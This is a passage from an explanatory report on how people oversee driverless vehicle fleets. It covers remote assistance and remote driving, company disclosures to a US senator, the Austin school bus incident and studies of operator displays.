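# Human oversight of automated vehicle fleets: monitoring, emergency stops and manual takeover

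## What does it mean to oversee a driverless fleet?

Robotaxis, driverless trucks and automated shuttles carry passengers and goods on public roads with no driver on board. The companies that run them still employ people to support the vehicles, mostly from control centres in another city or, in some cases, on another continent. These people answer questions from the vehicles' software, speak with passengers, deal with the police after a collision and arrange the recovery of vehicles that cannot move. Together, these tasks make up fleet oversight. One person may serve dozens of vehicles in a shift and so see each only briefly.

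### What the vehicle does for itself

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Its central concept is the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. When a cyclist swerves around an open car door, the task includes noticing the cyclist, judging where the bicycle is heading, slowing down and moving over. It does not include choosing a route, such as whether to take a bridge or a tunnel to the airport.

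An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software in a vehicle that does all of this driving for as long as certain conditions hold. A car that brakes by itself once, when a child runs into the road, has an emergency function but no ADS. A car that holds its lane while the driver has to keep watching the traffic has no ADS either.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. For an airport shuttle, the domain might be a single loop road, at low speed, without snow. Once snow settles, the shuttle is outside its domain even if it is still on the loop.

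Level 3 and Level 4 differ in whether a person or the vehicle must respond when the ADS reaches such a limit or fails. A Level 3 car in a motorway traffic jam drives itself and lets the person behind the wheel look away, but that person must resume driving when the car signals. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which is a stable stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue. For example, a robotaxi that loses a main sensor on a city street might pull in at the next free stretch of kerb and switch on its hazard lights. Driverless services depend on Level 4 because it doesn't require a person ready to take over the driving.

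A vehicle stopped at the kerb may be safe, but it is not taking its passenger anywhere. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), a group of German researchers and engineers, start from the premise that automated systems cannot yet handle every traffic situation that a human driver can. They treat remote operators as the way to close that gap.

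### Who watches and who waits

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro develop automated cars or passenger services, and Aurora develops driverless trucks. Their answers describe the jobs in some detail, though these are the companies' own accounts and several companies withheld figures as trade secrets.

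Remote assistance agents mostly wait for vehicles to request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. An agent takes a request from the automated driving system, usually deals with it in seconds and returns to a common pool, where the next request may come from any other car. Tesla's letter describes operators who watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns the connections. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes specialists who respond to triggers from a truck, which must remain safe even if nobody replies. Zoox's arrangement is less clear-cut. Its staff monitor the fleet's robotaxis but, according to Zoox's letter, are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

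This approach depends on the ADS detecting when it needs help. If the software misclassifies a scene but assigns high confidence to the result, it may send no request, and an agent who is waiting for requests has no reason to check the vehicle.

Waymo also has a senior group, the Event Response Team, which works only from the United States. Its members respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, collect data for reports to regulators and coordinate towing. They too act in response to events, as do field crews, who go to the vehicle in person. If Motional's remote staff cannot resolve a situation, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone nearby.

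Dispatchers, by contrast, decide which vehicle goes where. Shi and colleagues leave dispatching and fleet management out of their framework because neither directly affects how a vehicle moves. A dispatcher watching a fleet map may not be able to see that one car has misjudged a junction. The word "dispatcher" causes some confusion in the companies' answers. Aurora compares its specialists' advice to what a traditional dispatcher gives a truck driver, while Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow each flight from start to finish.

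A safety driver, who sits in the vehicle during testing or early service, must watch continuously and be ready to take over at any moment. A remote driver must also watch continuously while driving the vehicle.

### Four kinds of remote work

Remote monitoring means observing the data a vehicle sends, such as its position, camera images or fault codes, without influencing its movement. Remote assistance means giving the ADS information, advice or approval while it continues to drive. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating from elsewhere in real time. Remote intervention falls between assistance and driving. Wolf and colleagues proposed this category in 2025 for single overriding commands: stop, release, deactivate, or sound the horn.

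Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation. They argue that people cannot monitor effectively without a defined objective, something to detect or react to, so monitoring always serves some other task. A company that says only that it "monitors" its fleet has not explained what its staff are looking for.

The harder distinction is between remote assistance and remote driving. J3016 defines remote assistance as the event-driven provision of "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The standard defines remote driving as performing "part or all of the DDT" (dynamic driving task) in real time. These definitions are based on what the person contributes, whereas Shi and colleagues look at how the vehicle uses that contribution, dividing its software into three stages.

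Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery truck. At the sensing stage, cameras and other sensors capture the scene, and the software works out the car's position, identifies the truck and predicts whether it will move. At the planning stage, one module picks an action, such as waiting or overtaking, another draws a collision-free path for it, and a third sets the speed along that path. At the control stage, a controller turns the path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

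Whether a person is assisting or driving depends on where the vehicle processes their input. If it does so at the sensing or planning stage, the person is assisting, because the automated driving system still performs the dynamic driving task and can check, change or refuse the input. If the input goes to the controller or the actuators, the person is driving, even if a function such as adaptive cruise control stays on.

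The two approaches usually give the same answer, but they differ on what triggers assistance. J3016 refers to a situation that the ADS cannot manage, whereas Shi and colleagues also include cases where an assistant notices a problem first, such as a defect that requires deactivating the vehicle. Waymo's practice also fits the J3016 wording poorly, because its cars send requests even when the ADS could confidently proceed. Unlike other definitions, J3016 allows a "remote" driver to be inside the vehicle, provided that this person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls.

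The test does not classify stop commands well. Shi and colleagues treat deactivation by a remote assistant as assistance, but a command sent straight to the brakes would reach the control stage, so the test would classify its sender as a remote driver even if that person never steered the vehicle. Treating remote intervention as a separate category avoids this problem.

### Three test cases

An ADS has stopped for a dark patch that it cannot classify, and an agent confirms that the patch is a shadow. Both approaches call this assistance, because the agent supplies a fact that the vehicle uses at the sensing stage. Shi and colleagues use the same example to show that the operator's equipment does not determine whether the operator is assisting or driving. An operator with a steering wheel and pedals might respond by "driving" straight over the patch. If the vehicle's software takes from those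 movements only the information that the patch is harmless, and then drives on by itself, the operator has assisted. By the same logic, someone who moves a car with a mouse is a remote driver if the clicks go to the vehicle's controller.

Assistance of this kind can still be dangerous. If the agent is wrong and the patch is a solid object, the ADS may disregard something it had correctly detected. Shi and colleagues consider a vehicle to be outside its operational design domain when it follows such advice into an area its own processing would have kept it out of. It cannot reliably avoid collisions there, and they require the agent to monitor it continuously. The companies' main assurance is that the ADS will refuse unsafe suggestions; Motional, for example, told Markey that its cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path. That protection is weakest when the agent is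 asked to judge whether there is an object at all.

An agent draws a line on a screen that takes the car around a parked truck and back into its lane. The vehicle treats the line as a proposal when planning its path, checks it against its sensor data, and works out its own steering and speed. This is routine work and counts as assistance under both approaches. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a recorded case in which the car delayed a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the vehicle instead proposed the path and the operator followed it by hand, with the freedom to deviate, this would be remote driving because the operator would be performing the driving task.

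Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training, and Waymo says it has never used remote driving.

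Whether the nudge counts as remote driving or assistance depends on engineering that Waymo has not described. Controllers handle values like speed and steering angle, so the description suggests that the nudge acts at the control stage, which would make it remote driving, however slow. If the planning software instead receives the nudge as a proposed manoeuvre, checks the surroundings and can reject it, the nudge is assistance. The J3016 wording is also open to dispute, because the person initiates steering and acceleration in real time but adjusts neither. A single nudge also resembles a remote intervention, but a series of them, with a person choosing each next angle from a camera image, would be hard to distinguish from driving.

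In 2025, an independent audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD examined whether Waymo's activities met the definition of remote assistance. Waymo reports that its practices conformed to the industry's guidance, but did not specify whether the audit covered the nudge tool. Tesla lists a short forward or reverse nudge among its operators' discrete commands. It also allows them to take direct control at low speed as a last resort, which is remote driving under either definition.

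An outsider therefore cannot apply the test by visiting a control room, because it requires knowing where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software, and companies seldom publish that. The answer matters because a remote driver needs a continuous, current view of the road, unlike an assistant whose vehicle stays within its design domain.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US market, had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 4,000 in October (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Herger (2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) estimated 4,000 to 4,500, with service in 15 US metropolitan areas. Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) also passed on a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the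 fleet in about ten weeks.

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from California's regulator showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles. Those miles need oversight too, and nobody is in the car to report a problem.

Two Chinese companies publish comparable counts. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter results, reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles at the end of October. About 2,300 of these are robotaxis; the company also runs automated buses and street sweepers. Together with Waymo's cars, the three fleets have roughly 9,000 robotaxis, though fleet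 totals can include vehicles that still have a safety driver.

The size of Baidu's service, Apollo Go, is harder to judge because the company's third-quarter results gave no fleet total. Drawing on those results, 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reported that the service had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter. The city count somewhat overstates the service's reach, since Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) notes that the 30 range from places where Baidu is only testing to places with fully driverless rides. In Wuhan, long its showcase, Baidu suspended commercial rides after many cars stopped abnormally in late March, and in November it was running road tests there to prepare a staged return.

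Figures for the staff who support these fleets are scarcer. In February, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time, including its Event Response Team. When Markey asked for the number of operators at each centre, Tesla and Aurora gave only the names of the cities.

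## What happens when a vehicle asks a person for help?

Most requests for remote assistance begin when a vehicle's software detects something but cannot determine what it is or how to respond. A robotaxi might come to a half-closed lane, an unlit traffic signal or a bus with something flashing on its side. The seven companies describe what happens next in their letters to Senator Markey, with Waymo giving the most detail.

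### From request to answer

A Waymo car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, while others require an agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo trains and tests its agents separately for each type of request, so software looks for an available agent with the right certification. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent has passed the test for.

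The ADS keeps control of the vehicle while it waits for an answer, and often it no longer needs one. For example, a delivery truck might pull off, or the car might roll forward until its cameras have a better view. Otherwise, an agent's answer takes seconds on average, including transmission both ways and the time the agent needs to look at the scene and respond.

Some questions need only a yes or no, while others include the car's proposed plan. Motional's agents receive the plan with a description of the situation, and can approve or replace it. In a crowded pick-up area, an agent might suggest two consecutive lane changes to reach an outer lane, so that the car does not have to wait for traffic to clear. Zoox's agents, called tacticians, can see and hear what the car's sensors detect and see what the ADS intends to do.

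The ADS then decides whether to use the answer. Waymo tests every software release to check that its system refuses unsafe path suggestions. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay what an agent suggests. Once the car has moved on, the agent returns to the pool and the company keeps a log of the exchange. Motional also uses paths reviewed by its agents as training data, so that its cars need less help in future.

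Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they have retrained. Motional also tracks how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request. Speed matters when a car is blocking a lane, but timing agents gives them a reason to answer before they are sure.

Waymo designs its collision alert to reach an operator in about a tenth of a second so that a person can confirm the crash. The car should pull over with or without that confirmation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described one crash in which a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit a student who had hurried into the road between two vehicles. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911.

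### How the companies differ

| Company | When the vehicle sends a request | What the person can contribute | If nobody answers or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The situation is ambiguous and context might help | Facts and suggested paths | The car keeps driving and looks for a place to pull over if it loses the connection |
| Motional | The situation is ambiguous or new, usually after the car has stopped or slowed right down | Approval of the car's plan, or another path | The car stops safely or stays stopped |
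| Zoox | The ADS needs more input | An assessment of the scene, or a suggested path | The car can pull over by itself |
| Aurora | Certain scenarios, such as an unusual road closure | Information and advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | The vehicle proposes something outside its pre-approved behaviour | Approval or a suggestion | Not stated |
| Nuro | The vehicle meets uncertainty or something unusual | Limited, structured input | The vehicle comes to a safe state |
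| Tesla | The ADS or a rider wants help | Advice, a new path, set commands and, as a last resort, direct control | Not stated |

The agent has a different role in May Mobility's arrangement than in the others. The vehicle already has a plan but needs the agent's permission to carry it out, because the plan falls outside the behaviour the company has approved in advance. A careless approval would let the vehicle do something its engineers had not cleared.

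Zoox monitors its tacticians' workload as well as its vehicles. If there are likely to be more requests than the staff can handle, it can bring in more tacticians, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders.

A late answer is a harder problem for Aurora because a truck on a freeway cannot stop in its lane and wait, so its trucks must stay safe without a reply. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, argues that a vehicle which stops operating when it loses contact with its remote staff must rely on them. It adds that this fallback works only if the vehicle can leave the road without guidance. A vehicle can depend on people to finish its trip but not to stop safely, and the companies' assurances cover only the safe stop.

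A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that even stopping to wait for help can cause problems. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, these requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

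A low average rate of requests would not have prevented this, because one cause affected hundreds of cars at once. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there have more context and send fewer requests.

The agents mainly respond to the vehicle, which creates another difficulty for people near a stuck car. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a street in Austin, Texas, in the middle of a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Bystanders shouted at the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, then got in and drove it into a garage. Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police said there were no serious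 consequences.

### How often people are asked

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, and in what share of cases a person's input changes the vehicle's driving plan. None gave a figure. The senator's office made this its leading finding, ahead of its criticism of Waymo's overseas staff, their foreign driving licences and the wide range in connection delays.

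May Mobility argued that the industry has no standard way of counting requests for help, so published figures could mislead. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and added that the number of requests is not material, because the automated driving system resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. Waymo also reported that requests per mile have fallen substantially as its software has improved.

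Waymo is right that counting every request would overstate how much help its fleet needs, because a car may send a request as a precaution and then resolve the question itself within two seconds. But Markey also asked for the share of cases in which a person changed the plan, which would have avoided that problem, and Waymo withheld that figure too. Even if the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves, people may still have to answer many. If a fleet sent a million requests a week and resolved 90% of them itself, people would have to answer the other 100,000.

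Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on how often its agents answer requests from its cars. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty around the clock, or 11,760 agent-hours a week, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is at most 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile. Assuming each answer took 30 seconds, the agents could have answered at most one request every 2.8 miles, or about 3.5 per paid trip. The true rate must be lower, since agents spend time waiting and the 70 include the team that handles collisions and police. The limit is too loose to be of much use, because it would hold whether a car needed an answer twice a trip or once a month.

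The San Francisco power cut produced one of the few public counts of anything close to vehicles' requests for help. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area, about two per car. California defines these as stops in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo disputes that they measure a need for help. It says that some of the cars were just in traffic and that only an expert review could establish whether an agent's help was necessary.

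More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo did not specify how many of those cars moved only after an agent replied. The count also comes from an exceptional day and leaves out requests that agents answered within two minutes, so it is weak evidence about ordinary service.

Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, which is plausible. But Motional did not disclose the rate or total number of interactions, so these percentages do not establish that its cars need less help overall.

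### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because they calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November.

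The Austin school district counted 19 incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses, Tanya Topka of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, noted in an email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The district wanted the cars off the road while children boarded and left buses. Waymo refused, according to safety researcher Phil Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

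In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance when a car encounters a stopped school bus, and the criteria the ADS or an agent uses to decide that the car may proceed. Less than six weeks later, an agent decided that a car could proceed at a stopped school bus.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident that began at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

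Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, in the lane to the right of the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus while it was loading children. There was no crash.

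The fault that Waymo had repaired had led cars to move on without human input in the autumn. This time, the car stopped correctly, detected its own uncertainty and sent the agent a relevant question. A correct answer would have given it good reason to stay stopped.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" might have meant that it was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent might also have had a poor view, or assumed from the passing traffic that drivers did not need to stop. The NTSB does not describe what the agent saw, how long the agent looked or what other answers were available.

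Markey's office used the case to ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. It did not mention that the agent was in Michigan, although the NTSB account it cites gives the location. The error came from a centre in the United States, so it does not show a risk of overseas assistance. A typical connection delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus before it sent the prompt. However, the NTSB has not ruled out that a frozen image misled the agent.

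Markey had asked Waymo for every crash, disengagement or near-miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo replied five weeks after the incident but withheld the answer as confidential. Motional told Markey that its agents had never contributed to a crash or a near-miss. The NTSB published its account of the incident two weeks after Waymo's letter.

In September 2026 the NTSB still marked its account as preliminary, and it has yet to name a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and the board's recommendations are not binding. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a review in November of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had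 received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The number of later incidents that involved an agent's answer matters for that review, because an update that corrects the car's own reasoning doesn't prevent a wrong reply from a person. The public may not learn that number. In a separate inquiry into a collision with a child near a school, NHTSA asked where the assisting agents were and how long any delay had lasted, but those answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

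### Can a vehicle reject wrong advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Markey's office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance, which is true only for some kinds of advice.

When an agent draws a path around a parked truck, the vehicle can check the path against its own sensor data. This check does not rely on the agent's judgment, because a path through a solid object is wrong no matter who drew it. Nothing that happened in Austin suggests that this check is weak.

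The car sent the question about the bus because its software had not settled the answer, so the software had no firm result to compare with the agent's reply. A vehicle can verify that a path is clear, but not a person's judgement about something it failed to recognise. For such questions, the ADS's ability to reject advice may offer little protection, even if the design allows it.

The law requires drivers to wait for a loading bus, however carefully they watch, because a child can appear from behind it too late for anyone to stop. Waymo noted in its recall report that a car passing a stopped bus still uses all its sensors to detect and avoid pedestrians. The company could argue that its safety check worked even on 12 January, because the car might well have braked if a child had stepped out. But a system that rejects only paths on which it predicts a collision will accept some manoeuvres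 that are illegal and carry a risk it cannot detect.

Software need not accept such an answer outright, though. It can keep its own estimate and combine the two. Suppose that agents answer this question correctly 99 times in 100, whether or not the signals are active. If the ADS puts the chance of active signals at 50% before it sends the prompt, a "No" reduces that chance to 1%. If it starts at 95%, perhaps because it has detected flashing red lights on a large yellow vehicle, the same "No" leaves a chance of about 16%:

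(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

That is far too high to drive past a bus. Software that combined the two sources would wait, but software that replaced its estimate with the agent's reply would go. The NTSB has not published the Waymo car's own estimate or how the system used the agent's "No".

Giving the vehicle's own estimate more weight makes it harder for people to correct its errors. People are useful in remote assistance partly because they can correct software that is highly confident but wrong, such as when it classifies a shadow as a solid object. If the car overrode its remote agents whenever its confidence was fairly high, it would stay stopped in front of the shadow.

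Because one of the two errors is more serious than the other, a company could let a single agent keep a car stationary but require a second agent to agree before the car passes something that might be a school bus. It could also split the prompt into two questions, so that the software cannot apply a "No" meant for one to the other. A second opinion would take more of the agents' time, and in an event like the San Francisco power cut it would lengthen the queue while hundreds of cars were waiting.

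## What does the operator's screen need to show?

A second agent's opinion on a difficult request adds little if both agents have the same poor view of the scene. A driver at the scene can lean forward, lower a window or look over a shoulder, but a remote operator has only the display. Designers can work out what it should show by starting from the decisions the operator has to make.

### Decisions about the fleet

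Someone who looks after many vehicles must decide which of them needs attention, how urgently, and whether several have the same problem.

A list of open requests shows which vehicles need attention. In *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024) tested a workplace from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) with such a list at its centre. A new request appears on the left with the vehicle's number, position and problem, and moves to the right when an operator accepts it.

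The list of requests needs to show where each vehicle is, whether anyone is inside and how long it has been waiting, because order of arrival is a poor guide to urgency. A car blocking a traffic lane with a passenger on board should come before an empty car in a depot that needs someone to check its back seat, even if the depot car sent its request first.

Lists also make a common cause hard to see. In an event like the San Francisco power cut, a list fills with hundreds of separate rows, while a map shows a cluster of stopped cars in one district. Colouring the cars by their reason for stopping would also help. Ten cars stopped at dark signals in one area suggest a power cut, while ten cars with the same sensor fault across the city suggest a bad software update.

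The DLR prototype shows one person the list, the map and the individual request. At Waymo and Tesla, software assigns the requests, so the agents who answer them don't choose between vehicles and have little use for a fleet map. Someone else has to watch for patterns and needs a different screen to do it.

The most relevant experiment on fleet displays involved drones. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of a city centre, a flat map, a text board with each drone's status, alerts, and the camera view from a selected drone. The pilots supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones that were inspecting buildings. Three times in each session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why they had stopped, and how many more were likely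 to stop within a minute.

Average scores on the questions about drone status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Scores on the progress of the inspection fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70. The pilots kept track of the overall job but lost track of individual drones, and some said they had switched to dealing only with problems. Six pilots are too few for a precise estimate, and GPS failures rose in proportion to fleet size, so pilots with larger fleets also had more problems to handle. There is separate evidence on how many road vehicles one person can support.

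An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the drone a pilot selected. Pilots complained that they lost sight of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced the zoom with a gentler movement and kept the flat map as a stable overview. The same problem could arise in a robotaxi control centre if opening one request covered the fleet map. Two pilots also wanted to group the drones, for example by building. Grouping stopped cars by street or cause would let a supervisor close a flooded road once instead of answering the same question for each car.

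### Decisions about one vehicle

An operator who opens a request needs to know what the ADS has detected, what it plans to do, why it stopped, what decision it needs, and what the car would do after each possible answer. Designers can easily overlook the last of these. "Yes" might let the car move at once or only when it next finds a gap, and "No" might keep it waiting or send it on a detour.

Mica Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness is a useful way to sort this information. It has three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's levels of driving automation. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a scene. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together for the task. Projection is anticipating what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who has not seen a cyclist cannot predict where the cyclist will go.

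One scene in the DLR experiment involves all three. A vehicle has stopped in front of a puddle that reflects the surrounding buildings. The operator has to see the puddle and the buildings, realise that the shapes in the water are reflections, and conclude that the vehicle can continue along its planned path without hitting anything.

| Display element | What the operator can learn from it | Level it mainly supports | How it can mislead |
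|---|---|---|---|
| Map | The vehicle's position, nearby closures and other stopped vehicles | Perception | It may lack a closure that began an hour ago |
| Live video | Road users, signals and obstacles | Perception | Trucks and fog hide things |
| Detected objects | What the ADS has registered and how it has classified it | Perception | An object that the ADS missed has no marker |
| Replayed video | What happened before the stop | Comprehension | The operator may mistake it for the present scene |
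| ADS state and reason for stopping | Whether the vehicle is waiting, needs an answer or has failed | Comprehension | The reason may rest on a misclassification |
| Vehicle faults | Whether the vehicle can carry out an instruction | Comprehension | Minor fault codes can bury a serious one |
| Passengers | Whether anyone is on board, distressed or trying to get out | Comprehension | A cabin camera may not cover every seat |
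| Planned path | Where the vehicle would go next | Projection | A line on a screen does not show when the vehicle will move |
| Time waiting | How long the vehicle has been in the way | Projection | It encourages a hasty answer |
| Connection quality and age of the picture | Whether the rest of the display is current | All three | A frozen picture looks like a quiet street |

How current the picture must be depends on the decision, and the requirements are stricter for remote driving. A picture that is two seconds old is good enough for confirming that a dark shape is a puddle, because the puddle will still be there. But if the operator is choosing when to turn left, a car approaching at 40 km/h could be about 22 metres closer than it appears in the same picture. The display should therefore show the picture's age in seconds and make it obvious when the video stops updating.

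### Tests of a complete workplace

DLR's workplace has seven screens. The three at the top show live video from the vehicle. The three below them show the technical state of the vehicle and fleet, the list of requests, and a map. A touchscreen at the bottom shows the vehicle's immediate surroundings in detail, and the operator uses it to release the vehicle, set points along a new path or choose another route.

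Schrank and colleagues tried it with 34 people aged 23 to 31. All had the kind of technical qualifications that German law requires of a "technical supervisor", its term for this role. They handled three simulated situations: the puddle, a parked vehicle blocking the lane, and a closed road. In some trials they also listened to a series of digits and said whether each one matched the previous digit or, in a harder version, the digit two places back. The digit task stood in for other work that might compete for an operator's attention.

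Participants took about six to eight seconds to accept a request, with or without the digit task. Without it, participants then needed an average of 33 seconds to release the vehicle at the puddle, 51 seconds to set a path around the parked vehicle and 46 seconds to choose a new route. The harder digit task lengthened these times to 34, 54 and 54 seconds. It also lowered participants' ratings of their own awareness from about 7.6 to 6.0, on a scale from −5 to 13, and raised their workload from about 6.5 to 10.3, on a scale from 1 to 21.

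The experiment may understate how much doing two things at once impairs performance, because the trials without digits always came first and participants had more practice by the time they began the digit task. They were even slightly faster with the easier digit task than with no digit task.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured speed, workload and self-rated awareness, but not whether participants gave the right answer. The display also suggested an action for each request, such as "Give Clearance". The suggestion was always appropriate, so a participant who clicked on it without looking at the video would have done well. The results show that people with a technical background can learn to operate this display within minutes, but are weak evidence that it helps anyone understand a scene.

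### What awareness ratings measure

Most of these studies use a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Participants rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The researchers then calculate:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

A person who feels calm and well informed gets a high score, even if they have misread the scene. Xu and colleagues' method of freezing the simulation and asking questions is less likely to give that person a high score, because the answers are right or wrong.

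In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a display that operators can feel. Eighteen postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated automated car or drone until up to three other vehicles converged on it. In one condition, they had four camera views. In another, the screens were off and they wore a vest that vibrated at a point matching the direction of each approaching vehicle. In a third, they had both the camera views and the vest.

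| Display | Self-rated awareness, car | Self-rated awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Cameras and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

The vest reliably raised awareness ratings, but the small differences in workload between displays could have been chance. People who wore the vest and could see nothing rated themselves as more aware than people with only the four camera views. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for awareness of hazards, but the vest gave its wearers the direction of every hazard, whereas people with only the cameras had to find the hazards themselves.

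After each trial, participants also said how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. Wang and colleagues did not publish how accurate these reports were, so the vest may have made people better informed or only more confident. They cite an earlier comparison in which scores on this questionnaire matched operators' confidence more closely than their knowledge. The trials were also short and each included a hazard, unlike a shift of routine requests.

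In remote assistance, vibration could direct an operator's attention, for example to a cyclist coming up behind the vehicle while the operator watches the front camera. But it cannot show whether a truck has its hazard lights on or what a police officer's gesture means.

### Video or the machine's interpretation?

A display can add the ADS's interpretation of the scene to the video, usually by drawing boxes around the objects it has detected. The strongest evidence for doing this comes from foggy conditions. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants assisted a simulated shuttle at a busy junction where it could not receive data from the traffic light. They watched oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and pressed a button when they judged it safe to turn left.

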